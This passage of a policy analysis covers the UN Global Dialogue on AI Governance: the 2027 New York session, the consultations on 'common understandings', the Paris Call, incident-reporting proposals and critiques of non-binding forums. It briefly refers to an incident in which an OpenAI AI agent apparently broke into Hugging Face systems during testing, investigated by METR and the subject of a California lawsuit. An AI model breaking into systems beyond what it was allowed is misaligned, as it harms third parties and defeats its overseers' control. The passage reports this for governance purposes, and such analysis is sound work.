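It could have been more useful afterwards. In the third cluster, the adviser from the United Arab Emirates had said that if a safety failure occurs in one country, there is "no guaranteed path" for the lesson to reach regulators elsewhere. Under a system like the one Costa Rica proposed, OpenAI or the American authorities could have sent other governments a report in a common format. Under the compact's rule, they would have had 72 hours to report. Regulators could then have asked other developers whether their agents could communicate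 in the same way.

Such a system would still depend on what counts as an incident. A company might argue that strange behaviour during a test is a research result, at least until an outsider suffers damage. Xinhua reports that at the Security Council in September, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for sharing new threats. Governments have a good opening to agree on such measures, because a leading scientist and the company responsible for the break-in have asked for nearly the same thing.

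The response came mainly from American institutions. METR published its findings in August. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Most other governments had to rely on what OpenAI, METR and the court made public.

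Ten months is far too long to wait for a warning, but the Dialogue can still use the case to discuss a rule for the next incident. The 2027 Co-Chairs could invite OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR to explain the case to delegates in New York, and ask the Panel for a brief on how developers contain agents during tests. Neither step requires a new resolution.

### Paris and a one-year deadline

A smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies moved faster, signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and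 China did not.

The Dutch government published what appears to be the same text under another title, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It describes the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The Co-Chairs of the Dialogue reached almost the same conclusion in September. The Paris signatories also made a promise about incident alerts, and they included some of the companies that would have to send them.

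The Dialogue brought 163 delegations to Geneva but obtained no promise from any frontier developer, while the Paris Call has such promises but involves only six governments. The Paris Call's pledge on incident alerts would be the most useful part for the Dialogue to adopt. Governments could ask the companies to extend it to every country that an incident affects, which would require little more than a list of contacts.

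On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This was a much larger request than the one he made in July, when he asked for common baselines without a date. He added a deadline and a body to check compliance, both of which most proposals for the Dialogue lack.

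A year is a short time to agree on a framework of this kind, since governments needed eight months just to negotiate the rules for a yearly meeting. A text limited to incident reporting and common tests would be possible in that time, but independent oversight of frontier developers probably would not, because the United States rejects international control of AI. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for the framework, and Chatham House warned in August that a new Secretary-General might give the Dialogue a lower priority.

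## What is due in New York in 2027, and does the Dialogue continue after it?

The second session will have the same parts as the first, but its Co-Chairs must also get governments to agree on "common understandings" about AI governance, which the first Co-Chairs did not have to do. They must do this in time for a review at which the General Assembly may decide the Dialogue's future.

### Paragraph 8, phrase by phrase

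The UN General Assembly fitted this task into one sentence of resolution 79/325.

| Phrase | What it means |
|---|---|
| "Decides that the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue" | This is an instruction, and it is addressed to the 2027 Co-Chairs. |
| "will hold intergovernmental consultations" | Governments talk to each other. The Assembly set no dates, so the talks can take place before the May session, after it, or both. |
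| "to agree on common understandings" | Governments have to accept the result. The Assembly did not define the term. |
| "on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance" | The subject is what countries should work on together, and not how each regulates AI at home. |
| "taking into account the summaries of the previous Dialogues" | Governments must consider the Co-Chairs' summaries but need not follow them. |
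| "and contributions from other stakeholders" | Companies, researchers and campaigners can submit views but have no part in the agreement. |
| "as an input to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact" | The text goes to the Assembly's review, where governments can adopt it, change it or leave it aside. |
| "and to further discussions" | Governments can also use the text elsewhere. The Assembly did not specify where. |

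An agreement on "priority areas" could be modest or ambitious. Governments could agree only on a list, such as child safety, testing and incident reporting. Or they could agree on what should happen in each area, for example that a government will warn others in a common format when an AI system in its country causes a serious incident. A list is much easier, but even that will take some work, because governments start the consultations divided over priorities. As the Center on International Cooperation points out, the Geneva Co-Chairs wrote in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

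The timing is also unclear. The Assembly referred to "summaries" and "Dialogues" in the plural, but only one Dialogue will have taken place when the second session opens. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes the summaries from both Geneva and New York as feeding into the consultations, which would mean the consultations finish after May. The Geneva summary took nine weeks to appear. If the next one takes as long, it will come out in early July 2027, about two months before the Assembly's 82nd session opens. Governments can't negotiate much in that time, especially with many diplomats away in August. A safer plan would be to consult over the winter, discuss a draft in May and finish it during the summer.

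### Two texts with the same authors

The United Nations' official list of appointments, *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes*, gives only two formal duties for the Co-Chairs of the Geneva session: identifying the main topics and drafting a summary. The 2027 Co-Chairs have both duties and are also responsible for the consultations.

The Geneva summary is the Co-Chairs' own account, while the common understandings can contain only what governments accept, so they will probably be much shorter and less frank. But a government that has accepted them will find it harder to dismiss them later as someone else's view.

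Co-Chairs who do both jobs have a reason to play down disagreements in the July summary, because they are also trying to bring governments together over the summer. Playing them down would make the summary less useful to anyone who wants to know where governments stand. The current Co-Chairs, Ambassadors Williams and Cha, could reduce the problem by publishing the summary quickly, before the hardest part of the talks.

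### What the Assembly left open

#### The form of the text

The Assembly sometimes specifies the kind of document it wants from a negotiation. The United Nations list includes a "declaration agreed by consensus" on sea level rise and a "concise and action-oriented political declaration" on pandemics. Paragraph 8 names no document, but "consultations" can still end in a formal text if governments want one. For a 2026 forum on migration, the Assembly asked for consultations "with a view to agreeing on the Progress Declaration".

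The common understandings could therefore become a separate declaration, a paper attached to a letter from the Co-Chairs, or a chapter in the outcome of the Compact review. Camelli and de Mooij prefer a roadmap with technical annexes. A short paper is the most likely result because there is little time and governments dropped the idea of a declaration in 2025.

#### Its legal weight

None of these forms would bind a state unless governments later put the content into a treaty. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) argues that non-binding norms still have some value because they let states agree on basic principles and on what they expect of each other's behaviour. The form would also affect the text's standing. Few people remember a paper attached to a letter, but later UN resolutions can easily build on a text that the Assembly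 has adopted.

#### Whether one state can block it

The Co-Chairs will almost certainly try to win every government's support, because paragraph 8 uses the word "agree" and the UN usually works by consensus, although the paragraph does not require it. A single determined government could therefore hold up a sentence or the whole text during the consultations.

One state can block consensus, but other governments could probably still get a text adopted. They could persuade the objector to let the text pass and dissociate itself from the parts it dislikes, as the United States did in 2025. Or they could put the text into an Assembly resolution and pass it by majority vote, much as they appointed the Panel's members over American opposition.

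However, a vote would be a poor way to reach common understandings on frontier AI, because the United States, which has more influence over the leading developers than any other government, might vote against them. A vote on capacity-building would do less damage, because other countries can pay for training and computing power without American consent.

#### The part of stakeholders

The Co-Chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account. They may also publish drafts, hold hearings and explain what they did with the advice, but they do not have to. The questionnaire before Geneva let people select up to four broad topics, which gives little help to someone drafting specific text, such as a sentence on incident reports. For 2027, it would be better to publish a draft and ask for specific changes to it.

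### The new Co-Chairs

On 16 October 2026, Khalilur Rahman, the President of the General Assembly, appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). Both are their countries' ambassadors to the UN in New York. The article describes their role as preparing the session and does not mention the consultations, which are likely to be the harder part.

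Williams has experience of arguments about UN procedure, having co-chaired the Assembly's working group on strengthening and revitalising its own work in the previous session. In September, her country's acting prime minister, Geoffrey Hanley, called for developing countries, and small island states in particular, to have a meaningful role in shaping AI (ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026)). Cha represents South Korea, which hosted the 2024 AI summit and has its own AI law, chip makers and model developers. His or her government therefore has more at stake commercially than El Salvador's or Estonia's did, but it also has officials who know the technical questions.

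Williams and Cha have just over 28 weeks between their appointment and the New York session, compared with the just over 35 weeks that the first Co-Chairs, López and Tammsaar, had before Geneva. The session, on 3–4 May, is back to back with the twelfth meeting of the UN forum on science, technology and innovation, according to the United Nations. In mid-November, the UN's page for the session gave the dates, the city and the Co-Chairs' names, but no timetable for the consultations. De Mooij, of the Center on International Cooperation, wrote on 12 November that the Co-Chairs were still shaping their roadmap.

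### The months between the sessions

In a piece published by the Center on International Cooperation in September, de Mooij argued that what governments do before May will matter more than the two days in New York. He advised the Co-Chairs, governments and stakeholders to begin with the Geneva summary, which lists areas of convergence to build on and gaps to close. He put child protection first among the subjects that could move "from visibility to cooperation".

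In November he added that the Co-Chairs should consider how to use what already exists, including the four clusters and the coalitions and initiatives that have formed around them. This is practical advice because the Co-Chairs are two ambassadors with a small secretariat. A group that already works on testing methods, for example, could draft a page on testing for governments to amend.

Child protection is a sensible place to start because almost every government supports it in some form. But the Co-Chairs could spend the winter on it and arrive in May with only a text that nobody ever opposed. They could guard against this by also taking up a harder subject. Incident reporting would be a good choice because the United States and China already have a bilateral deal on it.

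The Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, has given the Co-Chairs more material. Guterres made his call for a global framework on AI risks at its close on 23 November. He said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, for countries without their own to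 share.

The Bridgetown proposals combine frontier safety with computing power for poorer countries. Such a bargain is probably the best chance of getting frontier risk into the common understandings, and Williams, as a Caribbean ambassador, is well placed to suggest it. The timing also fits, since Guterres's one-year deadline expires in late November 2027, about two months after the Assembly's 82nd session opens.

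### When is the high-level review?

The Assembly placed the review of the Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Tanner and colleagues write that the review coincides with the Dialogue's May session in New York, but that session falls within the Assembly's 81st. A delegation that expected the review in May would think the common understandings had to be ready before the Dialogue began, when it will have the summer to finish them.

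The Center on International Cooperation dates the review to September 2027, which is plausible because leaders come to New York that month. But the resolution specifies only the 82nd session, which lasts until September 2028. A review in spring 2028, for example, would give governments more time to agree on a text, but the UN would have to start planning a 2028 Dialogue before knowing what the Assembly wanted from it.

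Williams and Cha will probably have to hand their text to other people at that point. The Assembly made the Dialogue's Co-Chairs responsible only for the AI text, and it normally appoints separate diplomats to lead a review. Those diplomats must cover the whole Compact, from internet access to data, and may not want to reopen AI. A short text that governments have already accepted is more likely to be kept than a long one with disputed passages.

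### Could New York be the last session?

Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought so. In their view, the Dialogue is "currently mandated to convene only once more", whereas the Panel has a three-year remit. The resolution contains three provisions on the question:

- in paragraph 5, the Assembly decides to convene the Dialogue "annually" and gives no end date;
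- in paragraph 6, it decides that the Dialogue "will initially be held" in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027;
- in paragraph 12, it provides that the "continuation" of the Panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the high-level review.

One can read these provisions as a mandate for two sessions, in which case the Dialogue would lapse after New York unless the Assembly renews it. The Assembly chose host events only for 2026 and 2027, and people don't usually decide on the "continuation" of something that would continue anyway.

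The other reading, that the Dialogue meets every year until the Assembly stops it, fits the wording better. "Annually" and "alternating between Geneva and New York" would be strange terms for a series of two meetings, and "initially" implies that more will follow. The Assembly also wrote that it "may" take a decision, so it need not. It would be odd for a body established without an end date to end because the Assembly never made an optional decision. A narrower version is also possible, in which the Assembly would review the Dialogue's tasks and format but not its existence.

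The Assembly set no lifetime for the Panel, and three years is only the length of its members' terms. This weakens the contrast participants drew between the Panel and the Dialogue, as does paragraph 12, which covers both bodies equally. If the Dialogue ended in 2027 and the Panel did not, the experts would still have a duty to present a yearly report at the Dialogue, which would no longer meet.

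The two readings lead to different results only if the Assembly decides nothing, because a decision to renew, change or end the Dialogue would apply under either one. Without a decision, a 2028 session would be due in Geneva under the annual reading. The President of the General Assembly could appoint Co-Chairs under paragraph 7 without a new resolution, and the ITU's AI for Good summit would be an obvious host event. But a government that opposed the Dialogue could argue that the mandate had run out and object to paying for the session. The UN Secretariat would then have to choose between the readings, which international officials dislike doing when a large contributor is on one side.

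Renewal with changes seems the most likely outcome. Opponents would need a majority to end the Dialogue, and only two countries voted against the Panel in February. Most developing countries have good reason to keep the Dialogue because it gives them a place in AI governance discussions that they lack elsewhere. The debate will probably be over a longer session, a negotiated outcome, travel funding or a permanent secretariat. The G77 and Iran asked for some of these in 2025, and the United States opposed negotiations of any kind. Even if a vote settled the rules, the United States could still decline to attend.

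This also affects the common understandings, because governments will have them when they discuss the Dialogue's future. If the consultations fail, opponents will have a simple argument against renewal. Williams and Cha therefore have a reason to settle for a modest text that everyone accepts, even though a more demanding one would better show the Dialogue's purpose. De Mooij expects their choices to set a precedent for the Dialogue beyond its current mandate.

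### Guterres's successor

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the UN had not chosen his successor by early December. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council's tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November, again produced no winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, had the most support, with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight members in favour, and only one permanent member opposed her.

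The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree on a new secretary-general (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect that one of the UN's under-secretaries-general would act as a caretaker. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, has said that the Council may need "contingency plans".

A gap between Secretaries-General would not stop the consultations, because the Secretary-General does not choose the Dialogue's Co-Chairs or topics and has no role in paragraph 8. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends the Panel's members, whose terms run until 2029, and arranges secretariat support. The secretariat support matters more in 2027. A new Secretary-General who wanted to cut costs could move the few officials who work on the Dialogue to other tasks, and the Assembly's wording about "existing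 resources" would give the Co-Chairs little basis to object.

The larger effect would be on projects that depend on Guterres himself. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) names four that he announced in Geneva: the child safety pledge, the network for capacity-building, the Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. It calls building on these a key task for the next Secretary-General. No government has to continue any of them, so a successor with other interests could let them fade without an announcement. A caretaker could keep the Dialogue's staff in place and book the rooms for May, but would have little standing to raise money for the fund or to press governments for the framework that Guterres wants by November 2027.

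## Can a forum without binding powers produce more than statements?

Critics of UN meetings often call them talking shops. Applied to the Dialogue, the charge is an argument in three steps:

1. The Dialogue cannot bind any government or company.
2. Researchers, campaigners and international bodies have already documented the harms of AI.
3. More discussion therefore adds little, and governments may use it as a substitute for action.

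Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, made this case in August 2026, six weeks after the Geneva session. They concluded that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue", though they praised its organisers for asking people what it could add instead of taking its value for granted.

They also criticised speakers in Geneva for seldom identifying the companies and governments responsible for particular harms. And they objected that the programme treated access to AI as good in itself, as if a country with little AI simply had a shortage to make up. On that assumption, nobody has to ask who profits when the country buys more AI, or whether the systems work.

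### How well the argument holds up

The Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and nobody involved disputes this. That matters less if governments use what they hear there when exercising their own powers. Speaking to journalists in Geneva, Annalena Baerbock gave the example of Grok, an AI app that let people produce undressed images of women and girls. According to the United Nations transcript, she said the feature was soon disabled after India objected and access to the Indian market was at stake. India did not need the Dialogue for this, but a smaller country might, because its minister could meet the Indian officials in Geneva, copy their demand and make it jointly with neighbouring countries.

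Some of the harms are already documented, but others are not. CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, which more than 100 organisations supported, argues that "the challenge is no longer knowing what to do". That is convincing for AI-generated images of child abuse, but much less so for frontier risk, since the Panel could not say how far AI increases the danger of biological weapons. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more deliberation from harms that are already documented.

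Evidence of harm also does not settle what governments want from AI. Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* that governments agree AI needs governing but disagree about the purpose, which might be economic growth, scientific discovery or strategic advantage. Discussion can narrow such a disagreement if delegates raise it, but Komaitis thinks those in Geneva gave too little attention to corporate monopolies, lost jobs and mass surveillance because they wanted to preserve diplomatic harmony.

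There is less evidence that talk takes the place of action. Neither article names a law, treaty or investment that anyone put off because the Dialogue existed. In the months after Geneva, governments signed the Paris Call and founded the Shanghai organisation, and the United States and China made their deal on incidents. The Dialogue does take up diplomats' and campaigners' time, which is a burden for small missions and organisations. But ending it would not bring a treaty closer while the United States opposes one. Komaitis expects the disputes that the UN avoids to move to national capitals, company boardrooms and smaller groups, where fewer people have a say.

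The criticism about responsibility is fair when applied to the Dialogue. The four areas of convergence in the Co-Chairs' summary, as reproduced by the UN Innovation Network, mention companies only to say that none can govern AI alone. The Co-Chairs were free to be more specific. Aneja and Gupta criticised the Panel on the same ground, but the Panel has since done better. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September it published an account of the Hugging Face break-in that named OpenAI. The 2027 Co-Chairs can also name developers in their summary, since the Panel's 40 scientists have already done so in a UN publication.

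The criticism about access is harder to answer, because some observers think access offers the best chance of results. In EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns write that universal access to AI "could actually deliver some commitments". They do not expect basic principles of governance to produce a common understanding. If both articles are right, the Dialogue is most likely to produce commitments on access, and these would be of doubtful value.

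The proviso that countries must also be able to set conditions on access offers a way out. For example, a ministry that could run its own trial before buying a chatbot for every school would discover the kind of harm to learning that the Panel reported from Türkiye.

#### Replies from the Co-Chairs and other supporters

On the first day in Geneva, an AFP reporter asked whether the session would produce anything concrete. López promised "more than simple speeches" and named two texts, the Co-Chairs' summary and the common understandings, along with the Partnerships Hub. She described the Hub's entries as initiatives "that are already happening", so they were not results of the session.

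Some participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. One speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra conductor, instead of creating new frameworks.

Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025, so there is plenty to coordinate. One of the six annexes in their proposed roadmap would map the existing bodies and compare three ways of connecting them: a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory. But coordination works only if the other bodies adjust what they do, and the Dialogue cannot require the OECD, the G7 or the standards organisations to do so. Even the G7 has trouble coordinating its own work. It updated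 its reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but its leaders' texts a month later did not mention the process behind the framework.

The governments that pushed for the Dialogue may judge it differently. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many of them value it for its legitimacy. Legitimacy makes a decision easier to defend, but the Dialogue has not produced one yet.

### What a non-binding forum can achieve

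#### Setting the agenda

A forum can persuade governments to deal with a subject they had neglected. This counts as an effect only if they take it up in a body with the power to act, and do so partly because of the forum.

Governments discussed AI in the General Assembly and the Security Council in September 2026, but the Dialogue was probably not the reason. The Center on International Cooperation cites breaches of government systems by AI agents and calls from people in the industry for slower development as background to the Council meeting. The Panel is somewhat more likely to have had an influence, because its account of the Hugging Face attack appeared just as the Assembly's session opened.

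Guterres has continued to urge governments to use both bodies. On 24 November he told the Security Council, "We must use them to build effective cooperation," as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He also repeated his calls for common baselines and a global framework. A Secretary-General can be expected to recommend the UN's own forums, so it would mean more if a minister from a country with frontier developers did the same.

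#### Shared terms and reporting formats

Shared definitions let officials compare what happens in different countries. If one regulator counts near misses as incidents and another counts only actual damage, the difference between 10 reports and 50 may be due only to their definitions. Shared definitions make comparison possible only if someone with authority over companies adopts them.

Most of the progress on incident reporting has come from outside the UN. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for public reporting in four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues. Others are encouraging the use of the OECD's existing incident classification. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed interoperable incident reports, but no government has adopted a format through the Dialogue.

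The Dialogue could adapt the OECD's classification instead of inventing its own. The Co-Chairs could circulate it, ask countries outside the OECD what it leaves out, and put the amended version into the consultations on common understandings. This would use the Dialogue's one clear advantage over the OECD, which is that every country can comment.

#### Coalitions of willing governments

A few governments can act first and let others join later. They need resources to pool, such as money, computing power or staff, and they need to keep membership open. Otherwise the coalition becomes another exclusive group like those the General Assembly created the Dialogue to supplement.

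Chatham House suggests two types of cooperation. In the first, countries could share computing resources and expertise to reduce their dependence on the United States and China. Brazil's national AI plan already supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa. In the second, regulators, researchers and AI laboratories could agree on standards for a single problem, such as watermarking or deepfake detection. Chatham House also warns that a badly handled effort could fragment AI governance further.

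The AI summits show that this route can lead to lasting institutions. Their declarations were not binding, yet Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* credits the early summits with setting up AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain and an international network of them. But the governments involved had money and technical staff, and many countries at the Dialogue have little of either.

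Child protection is the most promising subject for a coalition. Tammsaar told journalists that countries could put aside their ideological and political differences to work on it, and Baerbock said that they need not wait for all 193 member states to agree. 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* describes a campaign by more than 120 organisations and experts to require proof, before launch, that AI systems likely to affect children are safe and respect their rights. If ten governments wrote this requirement into law, they would achieve more than a statement from all 193 member states on the importance of protecting children.

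#### Money for capacity-building

Donors can announce money at a forum, and the publicity may lead them to give more. An announcement is worth little without a sum, a donor and a body that will spend the money. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) similarly calls for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress".

More than 150 countries have no computing hub for AI, according to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij. The UN's main response is the proposed Global Fund for AI. In July, Baerbock expected the UN to set it up before the New York session but could not say how large it would be. She added that "money is hardly the challenge" in a world of billions and trillions, and that the difficulty is spending it for everyone's benefit. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the Dialogue's own finances, since governments would not guarantee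 even the travel costs of delegates from poor countries.

The November summit in Barbados ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reports. Developing countries have heard many such appeals, and even a modest first payment would be better evidence of commitment than another appeal.

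#### A mandate to negotiate

Non-binding talks can prepare for a negotiation if the General Assembly or a group of states then decides to start one. Research ICT Africa hopes that the Dialogue's sessions may yield resolutions "if we are fortunate to reach consensus". The common understandings are the closest thing to a first draft for such a negotiation.

Camelli and de Mooij argue that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments brought scattered initiatives into a single framework. The comparison supports their idea of a roadmap, but on all three subjects governments first took a formal decision to negotiate, and the Dialogue lacks such a decision.

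### Two earlier UN processes

UN talks on cybersecurity did produce agreed norms, but slowly. Russia put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998, and a first group of government experts, which began work in 2004, could not agree on a report. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public in another country. The Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report, and in 2021 a working group open to every member state reaffirmed the norms by consensus. States still hack each other, but a government that accuses another of attacking its hospitals can now cite a standard that both have accepted. The expert groups were small, had a narrow subject and were instructed to write a report, and rival powers took part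 because they saw each other as a threat. Even under these conditions, agreeing on the norms took 17 years, which is far too slow for AI.

The Internet Governance Forum has remained a place for discussion. Governments agreed to create it at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, as a "non-binding process" with no oversight powers, and it has met every year since 2006. Its mandate allows recommendations "where appropriate", but it does not negotiate texts. People still value it, and many countries and regions hold their own versions. In December 2025 the General Assembly made it permanent. Research ICT Africa likens the Dialogue to it, because both can influence what others put on their agendas. But the internet could develop while governments talked because, as Komaitis explains, engineers wrote its technical standards and shared the aim of connecting every network. AI has no such shared aim, and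 its developers have commercial reasons to keep much of their safety work to themselves.

Governments must try to agree on a text in the 2027 consultations, which could give the Dialogue some of what the cybersecurity experts had. The Dialogue will resemble the experts' process more closely if the Co-Chairs limit that text to a few subjects.

### Which reforms fit the present mandate?

According to the statement of purpose quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue exists for discussion and the exchange of experience. A reform that improves either needs no permission, but one that imposes duties or creates an official body with a budget does.

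| Reform | Possible now | Needs a further decision |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties for AI companies | A model rule that governments can copy | National laws or a treaty |
| Enforceable red lines | A list of uses that governments already reject | National laws or a treaty, and a body to check compliance |
| Regional hubs | Regional consultations, or informal hubs that donors fund | An Assembly resolution, if hubs are to have a formal role and UN money |
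| Working groups between sessions | Informal groups of volunteers | An Assembly resolution, for official groups with UN funding |
| Fewer topics | The Co-Chairs can choose them | None |

Aneja and Gupta want mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines, and the five civil society coalitions behind the Global Network Initiative read-out want the Dialogue to lay the basis for binding standards of accountability. These proposals would change companies' behaviour the most, but they are also the furthest from what the Dialogue has the power to do. Even a new Assembly resolution could only open negotiations on a treaty.

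Some existing laws and processes could produce results sooner. The Global Solutions Initiative points to the Council of Europe's AI convention as a binding complement to the UN process. The coalitions suggest using the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records at the UN every few years. A government could ask others about their use of AI at the next review. Aneja and Gupta also mention purchasing standards, which a finance ministry can often change without a new law.

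Aneja and Gupta propose regional hubs that would hold recurring meetings, with the power and money to shape the Dialogue's priorities, in place of one-off consultations that feed into Geneva or New York. Hubs would bring in evidence from places where people use AI, and participants would spend less on travel. But hubs would need staff, and the UN offices that run the Dialogue are shrinking. The sensible course for 2027 is to try one or two with an existing regional organisation and a willing donor, then ask the Assembly for more during the review.

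The coalitions also asked for a working group on content authenticity and reliable information that would produce specific results before the New York meeting. Only an informal group could do so in the five months left.

A shorter list of topics would take the fewest resources of any reform and would probably be the most useful. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) told the organisers before Geneva that the Dialogue must "adopt a targeted agenda". Narrowing the agenda is harder than asking for it, because every topic has defenders. The same coalition helped write the July read-out, which calls for attention to the environment, data governance, gender, legal liability and much else.

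Still, the Co-Chairs have the authority to choose among topics. The four thematic discussions in Geneva ran two at a time and took five hours. The same five hours could instead hold two discussions of two and a half hours each, with every delegation in the room. The other topics could wait for 2028, if there is a session that year, or move to online meetings.

### Signs to look for

High attendance and a renewed mandate would prove little, because the Internet Governance Forum has had both without negotiating a text. These signs are better, and most of them should be visible by the end of 2027:

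- The common understandings name somebody who must do something by a certain date. A text that only lists important subjects would support the critics.
- A regulator adopts a definition, test or incident form and cites the Dialogue as a reason.
- A donor pays a stated sum into the Global Fund for AI, and the UN publishes who receives it.
- The American and Chinese governments and the leading developers answer questions in the discussion on safety. In Geneva, none of them was on its list of speakers.
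- The 2027 Co-Chairs report what became of the proposals made in Geneva, including Costa Rica's five measures and any that failed.
- Organisations with projects on the Partnerships Hub post results that outsiders can check.
- The areas of "emerging convergence" become more specific. If the same four return in different words, the consultations will have changed very little.
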